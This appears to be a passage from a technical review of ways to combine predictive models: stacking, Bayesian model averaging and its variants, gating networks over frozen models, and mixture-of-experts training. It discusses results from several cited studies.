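This condition also explains why stacking can keep a model that BMA discards. In the earlier two-model example, when all the weight is on model 1, the ratio of model 2's probability to the pool's is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 on type A queries and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on type B. The average is 1.078, which is above 1, so moving some weight to model 2 improves the pool. The posterior depends on the mean logarithm of the same ratio, which is −0.059, so every batch of data lowers model 2's posterior weight. Model 2 is worse on average but much better on half the queries, and only stacking gives it weight for that. At stacking's solution, with a weight of 0.708 on model 1, both models have a mean ratio of 1.

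Stacking can also find a single true model. If model 1 generated the answers, the ratio of any other model's probability to model 1's has an expected value of at most 1, because the other model's probabilities sum to 1. So mixing in other models brings no expected gain, and with enough data the weight goes to model 1.

The subsets in step 3 should keep related queries together, such as the X-rays of one patient, or the weights will look more stable than they are. Unstable weights are harmless if two candidates make nearly identical predictions, since moving weight between them hardly changes the pool. BMA is more sensitive to duplicates than stacking is. Yao and colleagues repeatedly added copies of one candidate while keeping the sample at 15 observations. The candidate's total weight under BMA kept growing and BMA's predictions got worse, but stacking's predictions did not change apart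 from numerical noise.

If the candidates still have parameters to fit, the first step needs leave-one-out predictions, in which each model predicts the answer for one observation after being fitted to all the others. Exact predictions require refitting every model once per observation. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate removing an observation. They refit exactly where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is unreliable. Frozen models don't need leave-one-out predictions, provided that they weren't trained on the answers.

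Stacking was introduced without a Bayesian justification. Le and Clarke give one for M-complete problems. They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference between the mean held-out loss and the posterior expected loss goes to zero as data accumulate, so in the limit the stacking weights also minimise the posterior expected loss. The proof does not apply to M-open problems in the strict sense, where there is no true distribution for the average to converge to.

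### Pseudo-BMA

Pseudo-BMA replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of a model's leave-one-out probabilities. If Eₖ is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, model k's weight is proportional to exp(Eₖ). This removes one serious weakness of standard BMA, its sensitivity to the prior. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose plausible values lie between −1 and 1. Widening its prior scale from 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior probability by about ten, but barely affects the fit or the leave-one-out predictions.

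For frozen models, however, pseudo-BMA is the same as BMA with equal priors. These models have no parameters to refit, so leaving out an answer doesn't change them, and the two products are identical. Pseudo-BMA weights therefore concentrate as fast as BMA weights.

Yao and colleagues also test a version, Pseudo-BMA+, that accounts for the limited number of queries. It uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which draws random weights for the queries, recomputes the model weights, and averages the results over many repetitions. After 100 queries in the two-model example, it would put about 0.86 on model 1, compared with 0.997 for BMA and 0.708 for stacking. After 1,000 queries, its weight on model 1 would be above 0.999. The averaging reflects uncertainty about which model is better, but that uncertainty disappears with more data, and the method still doesn't measure how well the models complement each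 other.

In the simplest simulation by Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. BMA converges to the candidate with mean 3, whose expected log loss is 0.08 nats above that of the true distribution. For a 60:40 mixture of the candidates with means 3 and 4, the excess loss is only about 0.01 nats. Stacking finds mixtures of this kind, and it had better log scores than BMA except at extremely small sample sizes.

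They then simulated regressions with 15 explanatory variables and between 5 and 200 observations, averaging over 100 repetitions. In the M-open version, each candidate used a single variable. Stacking did best at nearly every sample size, and Pseudo-BMA+ beat plain pseudo-BMA. BMA performed about as well as pseudo-BMA, and its advantage over selecting one model vanished as the sample grew.

In the M-closed version, the first candidate used the first variable, the second used the first two, and so on, so the largest candidate was the true model. With enough data, almost every method put all its weight on that model, but BMA did not, and its predictions were much worse. Yao and colleagues trace this to the priors on the parameters within each model. Frozen models have no such priors, so BMA's poor result here is not evidence against using posterior weights for them. Stacking gave unstable results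 in this test at extremely small sample sizes.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, with Pseudo-BMA+ as an approximation that needs less computation. The difference in computation matters little for frozen models, since both methods start from the same table of probabilities and the optimisation is easy. They compared only constant weights, so their results do not show how either method would perform against a gate.

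### A posterior over combinations

Minka's remedy is to ask which weighted combination of the models generated the data. For a linear pool with constant weights w, the posterior is

p(w|D) ∝ p(w) Πₙ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(yₙ|xₙ)

With a flat prior over the simplex, the peak of this posterior is the stacking solution. Because the pool is linear in its weights, averaging its predictions over the whole posterior gives the same result as a single pool that uses the posterior mean of each weight. In the two-model example, 100 queries give a posterior mean weight of about 0.68 on model 1, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.2. With more data, the posterior narrows around 0.708, so both models stay in use.

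Monteith and colleagues tested this idea, which they call Bayesian model combination (BMC), on 50 classification datasets. They trained ten decision trees on resampled data and gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, producing 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations with equal prior probability. They scored each combination by the number of training examples it classified correctly, using a model in which every label has the same chance of being corrupted. BMA applied the same scoring rule to the ten trees individually. On 100 examples, that rule gives a tree with 95% accuracy 17 times the weight of a tree with 94%.

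| Method | Mean accuracy on 50 datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| BMA | 81.64 |
| Single tree | 82.37 |
| Bagging | 82.79 |
| Boosting | 83.62 |
| BMC, fixed grid of weights | 83.93 |
| BMC, weights sampled adaptively | 84.02 |

Boosting trains trees in sequence, with more emphasis on examples that earlier trees got wrong. Monteith and colleagues conclude that BMC outperforms boosting, but the lead is only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. With the fixed grid, BMC was significantly better than two of the four rivals, apparently BMA and the single tree. With adaptive sampling, it was also significantly better than a third, apparently bagging.

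Two datasets also account for about 70% of BMA's average deficit against bagging. On "yeast", BMA scored 31.20% and bagging 60.04%, and on "cmc" they scored 41.96% and 53.63%. The posteriors came from the training data, much of which the trees had already seen. The experiment therefore supports combining the trees but doesn't test the frozen-model recipe.

Bayesians reply that the fault in all these results lies with the set of hypotheses, not with Bayes' rule. Another experiment by Monteith and colleagues fits this account. On a task they built so that one component of an ensemble was exactly right and the others were not, BMA's error was 0.006 and bagging's was 0.071. Clarke similarly treats BMA's sensitivity to the set of candidates more as a reason to assess that set properly than as an argument against BMA.

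The reply is correct about Bayes' rule, but a larger set still might not contain the truth. In the simulation with mean 3.4, no mixture of the candidates equals the true distribution, because mixing distributions with different means makes the result too wide. A posterior over combinations would concentrate on the closest mixture. That mixture is still wrong, but it is closer to the true distribution than any other prediction the analyst can deploy, including BMA's.

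### Stacking models estimated from different datasets

Stacking finds the best weights for a particular mix of queries, and those weights can change a lot when the mix changes. In the two-model example, the best constant weight on model 1 is 0.32 when 40% of queries are type A, 0.708 when 50% are, and 1 when 60% are. If the candidates were trained on different datasets, neither dataset is necessarily the right one for fitting the weights.

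Yan and Krueger (2026), in *Bridging Models and Modalities*, therefore require the analyst to first define a target domain, the population and setting for which the predictions should be good. They combined two models of how ride-hailing drivers choose between a conventional and an electric vehicle. One came from 304 choices by 152 drivers interviewed on the street, and the other from 200 choices by 40 drivers in a laboratory that also tracked their eye movements. The laboratory model needs data on visual attention, which the street interviews lack, so for street choices they filled in the average attention that laboratory drivers gave to the same scenario.

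Yan and Krueger fitted the weights using each model's leave-one-out predictions for its own dataset and ordinary predictions for the other. Without leave-one-out, each model would have had an unfair advantage on the choices it was fitted to. They then measured log loss on held-out drivers over ten random splits.

When the target was street choices alone, stacking, pseudo-BMA and bootstrapped pseudo-BMA all gave the street model the full weight. Their weights differed when the target was the pooled data, with about 60% street and 40% laboratory choices.

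| Method, pooled target | Weight on street model | Weight on laboratory model | Mean log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-BMA | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.625 |
| Pseudo-BMA with Bayesian bootstrap | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.617 |
| Stacking | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.613 |

On street choices, stacking had a higher average loss than the street model (0.515 nats against 0.467), so weights fitted to the pooled target would harm someone who cares only about street predictions. On laboratory choices, stacking had a lower average loss (0.760 against 0.863). It was slightly worse on most of them, but its advantage came from a minority where the street model had given the actual choice a very low probability.

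Yan and Krueger also varied the share of laboratory choices used to fit the weights from 20% to 50%. This changed the weights much more than the predictions. The laboratory model's weight rose from 0.095 to 0.426, while the loss on the same pooled test data stayed between 0.612 and 0.623 nats.

They report that combining models beat every baseline, but most of that improvement came from averaging each model over a posterior on its parameters, whereas the baselines used a single best-fitting set. On the pooled target, this averaging alone cut the street model's loss from 0.788 to 0.625 nats, and stacking cut it by only another 0.012. A single model fitted to both datasets had a loss of 0.666 nats, but it too used only best-fitting parameters, so it remains unclear whether stacking would beat a jointly fitted model that averaged over its parameters. Letting the weights depend on four characteristics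 of each driver, such as driving experience, reduced the loss from 0.613 to 0.582 nats, a larger gain than the 0.012 from stacking with constant weights.

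## Fitting a gate over frozen models

A gate can extend Yan and Krueger's driver-dependent weights to any feature of the query. Because the candidates are frozen, the only parameters to fit are those of the function that turns a query into weights, so fitting a gate is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

*Combining Estimators Using Non-Constant Weighting Functions* (Tresp and Taniguchi, 1994) describes an early version, which combines neural networks trained separately on different data. One of its rules weights a network by how likely it is to have had training data near the query, and another weights it in inverse proportion to the variance of its prediction there. The paper's example is two digit classifiers, one trained on American handwriting and one on European, which can confuse the two styles of seven. In a test on Boston house prices, two networks trained on different clusters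 of houses had errors of 0.69 and 1.19, while every query-dependent weighting had an error below 0.49.

These rules need the candidates' training inputs, or enough access to their parameters to estimate a variance. Companies that sell access to a model rarely provide either. Fitting a gate requires only the candidates' predictions and some labelled queries.

### The procedure

A gate can use the same table of predictions as stacking, with a description of each query added.

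1. Run every candidate once on fresh labelled queries and store the predictions. Divide the queries into three parts, for fitting the gate, choosing its settings and testing it. Keep related queries in the same part.
2. Choose a representation of the query, which is the list of numbers that the gate takes as input.
3. Fit a function, usually a small neural network, that turns this list into one score per model. The softmax function turns the scores into weights. The fitting minimises the mean loss of the combined prediction, not the loss of each candidate separately.
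4. Compare the gate with equal weights and with stacking on the second part of the data, and keep the gate only if its loss is lower. Measure the final choice once on the third part.

The stored predictions make it cheap to try many gates, since no candidate has to run again during fitting.

For tabular data, the gate's input can be the query's own columns. For text or images, it is usually the output of a pretrained network. The gate can also take the candidates' predictions as input. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues, 2024) does this, and can therefore use one method for images, text and tables. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (Gunawardena, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces each prediction to three numbers: its entropy, its highest probability and the gap between its two highest probabilities.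 These numbers cannot distinguish a correct prediction from an equally confident wrong one.

A gate can have just one parameter. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines a large and a small model using a reliability score for each. The weight on the large model is σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, Δ is the difference between the two scores on the log-odds scale, and β is a sharpness parameter. At β = 0 the weights are equal, and as β grows the rule approaches a hard gate. Choosing β needs far less data than fitting a gating network, but the result depends on how good the reliability scores are.

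The gate's starting point also matters. Gunawardena and colleagues, who predict which of 82 treatment protocols an ambulance crew will record, start their gate with all its weight on the current model. They then choose among saved versions of the gate, including the untrained one, by log loss on separate validation records. The same approach works with stacking weights. If the output layer's biases are set to the logarithms of those weights and its other parameters to zero, the gate starts out identical to stacking. If training never lowers the validation loss, the user keeps the stacking weights.

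Gunawardena and colleagues found that the gate improved log-likelihood consistently but slightly. Their whole learned pool was about as accurate as a plain ensemble of twelve training runs.

### How each answer moves the scores

Let f̄ = Σⱼ gⱼfⱼ be the probability that the combination gives to the correct answer on one query, so that the loss is −ln f̄. Raising the score sₖ slightly raises gₖ at the rate gₖ(1 − gₖ) and lowers every other gⱼ at the rate gⱼgₖ. The combined probability therefore changes at the rate gₖ(fₖ − f̄). Dividing by −f̄ gives the gradient of the loss:

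∂loss/∂sₖ = gₖ − rₖ, where rₖ = gₖfₖ / f̄

The quantity rₖ is model k's responsibility for the answer, the same posterior probability that Hinton derives in his lecture. Gradient descent moves each score in proportion to rₖ − gₖ, the model's responsibility minus its current weight, so a model's score rises when it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the combination did.

In the earlier two-model example, suppose the gate starts with equal weights. On a type A query, model 1 gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and model 2 gives it 0.5, so model 1's responsibility is 0.9/1.4 = 0.643 and its score moves by 0.143 times the step size. On a type B query, its responsibility is 0.5/1.3 = 0.385 and its score moves by −0.115 times the step size. If the gate's input doesn't reveal the type, both movements act on the same score and model 1 slowly gains weight. The movements cancel at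 +0.105 and −0.105 when model 1's weight reaches 0.708, which is the stacking solution. If the input does reveal the type, the gate has a separate score for each type, so the movements don't cancel and model 1's weight keeps moving towards 1 on type A and 0 on type B.

The same formula explains why a gate that mistakenly puts nearly all its weight on one model early in training may take a very long time to correct this. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.001 on a query where it gives the answer probability 0.8 and the other model gives it 0.5. The first model's responsibility is only 0.0016, so its score moves by 0.0006 times the step size.

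With squared error, which is common for numerical predictions, the gradient instead raises a model's score when its prediction lies on the same side of the combined prediction ŷ as the answer y. The gate may therefore give weight to an inaccurate model because its error cancels another model's.

### Localized model averaging

Gao, He and Yang (2026), in *Combining pre-trained models via localized model averaging*, apply this procedure to models from different sources, using a neural network with a softmax output as the gate. They compare the gate with equal weights and with "global weighting", which uses the constant weights that minimise the loss on the data used to fit the gate.

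In one example, two companies each fit a straight line to a cubic curve. One company has data only for x between −2 and −0.5, and the other only for x between 0.5 and 2. Each line is accurate in its own region and poor in the other. A gate fitted to 200 observations from the whole range gives each line a high weight in its own region, and the combination follows the curve well, which no constant weights can do.

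Their main simulation uses three fixed functions of five inputs as the candidates. The true function is a weighted average of the three, and the noise has variance 1. The table gives the mean squared error against the true function, averaged over 500 repetitions.

| True weights | Observations | Gate | Fitted constant weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary with the input | 100 | 0.36 | 6.34 | 6.03 |
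| Vary with the input | 900 | 0.04 | 5.95 | 6.04 |
| Equal | 100 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Equal | 900 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Constant but unequal | 100 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
| Constant but unequal | 900 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 2.08 |

When the true weights vary with the input, the gate's error is a small fraction of the other methods' errors, and more data barely reduces the error of constant weights. When the true weights are constant, the gate's error with 100 observations is 15 to 19 times that of fitted constant weights. With 900 observations the ratio is about as large, but the absolute gap shrinks from roughly 0.3 to 0.03.

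In another simulation, the true function is not a weighted average of the candidates. With 100 observations, the gate's error is 5.61, compared with 14.50 for fitted constant weights. With 900 observations, the errors are 3.66 and 13.95. The gate's error levels off because softmax weights keep the combined prediction between the lowest and highest candidate predictions, even when the truth lies outside that range. Likewise, a linear pool can't give the correct answer a higher probability than the best candidate does on that query.

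### What a gate costs in labelled data

The simulation also gives an estimate of how many labels a gate needs. In ordinary least squares, the expected error from estimating d parameters is about d times the noise variance, divided by the number of observations. The noise variance here is 1, so multiplying the error by the number of observations gives a rough value for d. The result is about 2 for constant weights, which matches the two free values in three weights that sum to one. The result for the gate is between 24 and 38 in every row of the simulation, well below the network's 147 parameters. By this measure, the gate needs about fifteen times as many labels as constant weights to reach the same estimation error.

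For log loss, the corresponding approximation is d/(2n) nats per query. With 1,000 labelled queries, a gate with 30 effective parameters would lose about 0.015 nats per query to estimation error, while two free constant weights would lose 0.001. The gate is worth fitting only if varying the weights can gain more than about 0.014 nats per query. In the two-model example the possible gain is 0.224 nats, so 1,000 queries would be ample if the type were easy to recognise.

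The figure of 30 applies only to this network with five inputs. A plain linear gate over four models has 2,307 free parameters if its input is a text embedding of 768 numbers. Even 5,000 labelled queries would be few for fitting that many parameters without a penalty or a shorter representation.

Gao and colleagues prove that their gate is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the data grow, the ratio of its expected loss on new queries to that of the best smooth weight function over the same candidates approaches 1. The theorem does not compare the gate with the best possible predictor. It also assumes that the candidates are independent of the data used to fit the gate.

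Two of the theorem's conditions limit its relevance to ordinary datasets. The first requires a certain quantity to approach zero as the sample size n grows. For bounded losses and weight functions without sudden jumps, this quantity shrinks like n to the power −1/(2p), where p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving it takes about a million times as much data. The quantity is part of a sufficient condition and does not predict the actual error, but its slow decline explains why Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of inputs first. The second condition requires the best possible loss, after subtracting noise, not to approach zero too quickly. When the true weights are constant, this loss is exactly zero, so the theorem does not cover those rows of the simulation, although the gate's error still falls there.

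### Gates on real data, and the model they compete with

Gao and colleagues tested the gate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took four networks pretrained on other images and retrained only the last layer of each. Each network received all the training pictures of four classes and only a few of the other six. The best single network classified 37.5% of the test pictures correctly. Combining the networks with equal weights raised this to 65.05%, and fitted constant weights gave 64.9%. The gate reached 66.1% with 5,000 labelled pictures and 70.0% with 50,000.

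Most of the improvement over a single network thus came from pooling, which needed no labels. The gate added one percentage point with 5,000 labels and five with 50,000. The labelled pictures came from the same training set as those used to retrain the candidates, which the procedure above rules out. Gao and colleagues report no results for a network trained directly on the gate's pictures. Convolutional networks trained on the full 50,000 routinely exceed 90% accuracy on this dataset, so someone with that many labels would have little reason to combine these four candidates.

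The housing test does compare the gate with a directly trained model. Gao and colleagues predicted the logarithm of monthly rents in Beijing and Shanghai from ten features, such as floor area and number of rooms. The candidates were separate models for each district, 13 of them in Beijing. When the candidates were neural networks, the gate had a lower error than every alternative, including a network trained directly on the gate's data. When they were random forests, a forest trained directly on the gate's data had the lowest error, and the gate's error was only slightly higher.

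Any labels that can fit a gate can also train a model, so comparing the gate with such a model is a more demanding test than comparing it with constant weights. A gate is attractive when the candidate models have learned something that the labelled queries can't supply, for example from data the user doesn't have.

In the test on toxic language, the candidates were four copies of TinyBERT, a small language model, each trained to recognise toxic sentences in Chinese, English, French or Ukrainian. The target languages were Hebrew and Hindi, which had fewer sentences. The gate, another TinyBERT, was the most accurate method in most splits, ahead of a model trained directly on the target language. Its accuracy fell as the number of labelled sentences fell, while the accuracy of constant weights hardly changed.

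### Candidates that only produce samples

Some image generators and other models return samples but no probabilities, so neither log loss nor the gradient above can be computed. Gong, He and Zhang (2026) fit a gate from samples alone in *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models*. They call the method MoEMA and its constant-weight version StaticMA.

Both methods use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. A typical kernel gives 1 for identical outputs and nearly 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions through the average similarity of samples drawn from them. For one query, the squared discrepancy between the true distribution and a weighted combination is

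A − 2 Σₖ wₖBₖ + Σₖ Σⱼ wₖwⱼCₖⱼ

Here Bₖ is the average similarity between model k's samples and the true answers, and Cₖⱼ is the average similarity between samples from models k and j. A is the average similarity between two true answers to the same query. Estimating A would take at least two observed answers per query, but A does not depend on the weights, so fitting them doesn't require A and takes only one observed answer per query.

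The B terms favour models whose samples resemble the observed answers, and the C terms favour variety. Suppose B₁ = 0.6 and B₂ = 0.5, and the average similarity is 0.8 between samples from the same model and 0.2 between samples from different models. Model 1's samples are closer to the observed answers, but the best weights are 0.583 for model 1 and 0.417 for model 2, because the two models cover different outputs.

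With constant weights, this is a quadratic optimisation problem over the simplex. MoEMA replaces the constants with the outputs of a softmax network and minimises the same expression averaged over queries. For a new query, it picks one model at random according to the gate's weights and returns a sample from that model, so the outputs follow a linear pool. For text and images, Gong and colleagues compute similarities between features from a fixed pretrained network. The number of kernel evaluations per query grows quadratically with both the number of models and the number of samples from each.

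The next table compares four tasks. CT Slices involves predicting the position of a scan along the body, and Protein involves predicting a property of a protein's structure. Both are scored by root mean squared error. ImageNet-100 involves generating a picture of a named class and is scored by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares features of generated and real pictures. The language task is scored by perplexity, the exponential of the mean log loss per token (a word or part of one). Lower is better for every measure. Gong and colleagues used the test data to pick the best single model, which slightly favours that model.

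| Task | Candidates | Best single | Equal weights | Fitted constant weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT Slices | One design, different training regions | 5.448 | 9.301 | 9.329 | 3.121 |
| CT Slices | Different designs, same training data | 1.776 | 2.177 | 1.703 | 1.544 |
| Protein | One design, different training regions | 5.170 | 4.980 | 4.914 | 4.393 |
| Protein | Different designs, same training data | 4.476 | 4.513 | 4.476 | 4.476 |
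| ImageNet-100 | Existing pretrained generators | 13.021 | 17.889 | 11.802 | 11.747 |
| Text continuation (perplexity) | GPT-2 fine-tuned on four sources | 77.606 | 47.681 | 47.809 | 47.004 |

The gate helped most when the candidates were trained on different parts of the input space. On CT Slices, its error was a third of the error with fitted constant weights. When the Protein candidates shared their training data, the gate gave no improvement. Simulations by Gong and colleagues show the same pattern. Compared with constant weights, the gate reduced the squared discrepancy by 1% to 26% when candidates of different designs shared their training data, and by 2% to 76% when their training data came from different regions.

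A large gain from gating can still leave the final prediction worse than that of a single model trained on the full data. On CT Slices, the best such model had an error of 1.776, well below the 3.121 of the gate over specialised models. Much of the gate's gain there made up for the specialised models' restricted training data. On Protein, the gate did better, with an error of 4.393 against 4.476 for the best full-data model. These comparisons are rough because the specialised and full-data models had different training splits.

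On ImageNet-100, the fitted constant weights accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Equal weights were much worse than the best single generator, which suggests that some candidates were weak for most classes, and constant weights can exclude those. On a second measure of image quality, the constant weights were slightly better than the gate, at 1.317 against 1.338.

In the text test, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one each on news, film reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions from Yahoo Answers. The models continued 16-token prompts with 24 more tokens. Weighting the models equally reduced log loss by 0.487 nats per token compared with the best single model, and the gate reduced it by only a further 0.014.

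The size of that last gain may be partly due to the task. If one model produces the whole continuation, BMA's guarantee relative to its best candidate also applies to an equal-weight mixture of four models. The mixture's total loss exceeds the best model's by at most ln 4 (1.39 nats), or 0.058 nats per token over 24 tokens. If the reported perplexities come from mixtures of this kind, no gate could have improved on equal weights by more than that.

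Weights fitted by kernel discrepancy also may not be the best by other measures. The discrepancy is bounded, so the penalty for giving the true answer almost no probability is limited, while the log loss can be arbitrarily large. In the text test, fitted constant weights had a slightly higher perplexity than equal weights. With the specialised CT Slices models, they had a much higher squared error than the best single model, although the fit could have put all the weight on that model. A typical kernel gives any distant sample a similarity near zero, while squared error keeps growing with distance. When candidates provide probabilities, it is better to fit the gate on the loss the user cares about.

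### Overfitting and how to limit it

When a gate overfits, its loss keeps falling on the queries used to fit it but rises on new ones, sometimes above the loss of constant weights. The weights it gives the models may also change sharply between similar queries, or when the gate is refitted to a different subset of the data.

Pineda Arango and colleagues tested gates and many other ways of combining frozen models on more than 240 datasets, which they grouped into seven collections. They fitted every method on validation data and divided its test log loss by that of the best single model. Their gate had a lower average than greedily chosen constant weights in two collections, such as 0.652 against 0.762 for one made up of image classifiers. In the other five its average was higher, barely in some and by more in others, such as 1.018 against 0.903. The gate did better in a separate significance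 test on the four collections with more than ten classes. Some of the more flexible combiners did far worse than either. LightGBM, which uses decision trees, had 5.4 times the loss of the best single model in one collection.

To limit overfitting, Pineda Arango and colleagues randomly hide three quarters of the candidates at each training step, so the gate can't rely on just one. Hiding a moderate number generally gave a lower loss than hiding none or nearly all of them.

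Another remedy penalises only the part of the weights that varies. Wakayama and Sugasawa (2024), in *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking*, write each weight as a constant plus a smooth function of the query and penalise the function's size. They estimate the penalty's strength from the data, and a strong penalty reduces the method to stacking. In two of their simulations, one model was better than the others almost everywhere, and the fitted weights were nearly constant, so the method did about as well as stacking. For land prices around Tokyo, with 186,149 training records, the mean percentage error was 16.5 with weights that varied over space and time, 17.2 with stacking and 18.3 with equal weights. The gain over stacking is modest for so much data. These weights need not be positive or sum to one, so the method suits point predictions and would need a softmax to combine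 probabilities.

Nabian and Choudhry (2025), in *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling*, instead reward high-entropy weights, which draws the weights towards equality. Their gate combines three networks that predict air pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface. Without the reward, the gate gave almost all the weight to the strongest network everywhere, and when they replaced one network with a copy of another, it gave the two copies very different weights. With the reward, the gate gave the copies equal weights, and its error for pressure was 0.08, against 0.10 for the best single network.

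Neither behaviour necessarily harms the predictions, although Nabian and Choudhry treat both as failures. As with stacking, uneven weights on identical models are harmless, and putting all the weight on one model is correct if that model is best everywhere. The responsibility formula shows how a gate can also do this by accident, so the result has to be checked against the loss on held-out queries. An entropy reward pulls the weights towards equality, which can do harm when some candidates are poor. On ImageNet-100, equal weights had a distance of 17.9, against 11.8 for fitted constant weights, so that pull would have made the pictures worse. Penalising departures from the stacking weights avoids this problem.

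### Posterior weights are missing from these comparisons

The constant weights in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues are fitted weights, not posterior probabilities, so neither paper tests a gate against BMA.

The difference can be very large, as in the simulation by Gao and colleagues where the truth is the equal average of the three candidates. Fitted constant weights had an error of 0.02 with 100 observations and 0.002 with 900, both lower than the gate's. With normal noise of variance 1, the expected squared distances of the three candidates from the truth are about 10.3, 14.9 and 6.2. The third candidate's expected log-likelihood is therefore about 2 nats per observation higher than the first's, so the posterior would soon put nearly all its weight on the third. BMA's error would then be about 6.2 however much data arrived, roughly 200 times the gate's error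 at 900 observations. A reader who took "constant weights" to mean BMA would wrongly conclude that BMA beats the gate in this simulation.

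## Separate training and joint training of the experts

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced the mixture of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They trained the gate and the experts together, so each expert improved on the queries the gate sent it. The most direct argument that MoE outperforms BMA is also about jointly trained experts, so it applies only in part to a gate fitted over frozen models.

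### How the loss makes experts specialise

Jacobs and colleagues wanted to prevent interference, in which training a network on one subtask disrupts what it learned about another. Earlier systems had already used a gate to divide the work among several networks, but their loss was the squared error of the combined prediction, (d − Σₖ gₖoₖ)², where d is the true answer, oₖ is expert k's prediction and gₖ is its weight. This loss pushes each expert to cancel the error left by the others, so many experts contribute to every case.

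Jacobs and colleagues considered two replacements. The first is Σₖ gₖ(d − oₖ)², the expected error if the gate picks a single expert at random according to the weights. The second, which worked better, is −ln Σₖ gₖ exp(−½(d − oₖ)²). Apart from a constant, this is the log loss of the MoE formula when each expert's predictive distribution is normal with mean oₖ and variance 1.

Suppose the true answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts predict 9 and 13, so the combined prediction is 11. The table shows how one step of gradient descent changes each prediction, in units of the step size.

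| Loss | Change to the expert predicting 9 | Change to the expert predicting 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the combined prediction | −1 | −1 |
| Expected error of one randomly picked expert | +1 | −3 |
| Log loss of the mixture | +0.98 | −0.05 |

Hinton's University of Toronto lecture shows why averaging is a bad training target with a case in which two experts are trained on the error of their combined prediction. The better expert moves away from the right answer to compensate for the other one. When they are trained on the expected error instead, both move towards the answer, but the worse one moves more. With the log loss, the better expert has a responsibility of 0.98 and does nearly all the learning, so the other can still specialise in different cases.

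The log-linear pool of these normal curves is another normal curve, centred on the weighted average of the predictions. Its log loss is half the squared error of that average, plus a constant. Training the experts through a log-linear pool therefore encourages them to cooperate in this case, while training them through a linear pool encourages them to specialise.

Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, describe two effects of training the mixture by gradient descent on its log loss. Gradient descent raises the weight of experts that predict a case better than average, and it improves each expert on the cases where its weight is high. The effects reinforce each other, so by the end of training the gate gives nearly all the weight on each case to one expert. At the start, the weights are equal and all the experts move towards the same average solution.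 They separate once small random differences make some of them better on particular cases.

Jordan and Jacobs extended the design in 1994 to a tree of gates, where each gate subdivides the region defined by the gate above it and the experts are the leaves. They trained it with expectation maximisation, which alternates between computing every expert's responsibility for every case and refitting the experts and gates using those responsibilities as weights.

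Jacobs and colleagues tested their method on recordings of four vowels, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Jointly trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about half as many passes through the data as single networks with a similar number of parameters, but all the systems classified 90% of the test cases correctly.

On a harder task with ten vowels, Nowlan and Hinton did find a gain in accuracy. For speakers absent from the training data, the mixture's error rate was 15.1% with two sound frequencies as input, against 23.3% for a single network. Adding the speaker's category (man, woman or child) and frequency range reduced the mixture's error to 6.2% and the single network's to 16.1%. Within the mixture, only the gate received this extra information. Nowlan and Hinton trained the mixture in stages, first by category and then by range. Neither vowel study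 compared the mixture with BMA or with separately trained experts.

### What changes when the experts are frozen

Frozen experts cannot improve on the queries they receive, so freezing them removes one of Nowlan and Hinton's two effects. For example, if two hospitals trained their classifiers on similar X-rays, both classifiers may fail on the same rare disease. A gate over the frozen classifiers can only choose between two poor predictions, whereas joint training could make one classifier a specialist on that disease.

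Training experts separately loses little if someone first divides the work sensibly. Jacobs and colleagues note that Hampshire and Waibel, in an earlier system, trained each expert separately on a subtask chosen in advance, which kept the experts from compensating for one another. A set of frozen models can resemble this system if their developers trained them on different languages or regions.

Freezing the experts also removes one risk of overfitting. Hinton warns in his lecture that training predictors on the error of their average can overfit badly, because together they form a much more powerful model than predictors trained separately. In *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles*, Chernov and Novitskij (2025) found that equally weighted ensembles of independently trained networks kept improving as they grew from two members to 64. Their results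 for jointly trained MoEs were less clear, and they suspect that these models overfitted as the number of experts rose. They did not test that explanation or compare the two approaches directly.

### Rushing's capacity argument

Rushing asks why MoE often predicts better than BMA, even though BMA has optimality guarantees within a fixed class of models. He argues that an MoE can represent functions that an average of the same kind of model cannot. He measures this capacity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

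A set of binary classifiers shatters a group of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some classifier in the set gets all the labels right. The VC dimension of the set is the size of the largest group it can shatter. Classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but no group of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

For ensembles, Rushing uses a textbook upper bound. If the members come from a class with VC dimension m, weighted votes among n of them have a VC dimension of at most

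n(m + 1)(3 ln(n(m + 1)) + 2)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this grows like nm. For an MoE with a hard gate and n experts from the same class, Rushing proves that the VC dimension is at least nm when the inputs are points on the real line and the class is closed under translation, which means that sliding any of its classifiers along the line gives another member of the class.

The proof takes m points that the class can shatter and slides them along the line to make n copies with no points in common. The class can shatter every copy because it is closed under translation. The gate assigns a different expert to each copy. For any labelling of the nm points, there is an expert for each copy that labels it correctly, so the MoE shatters all nm points. If the copies are far enough apart, the gate only has to divide the line into intervals.

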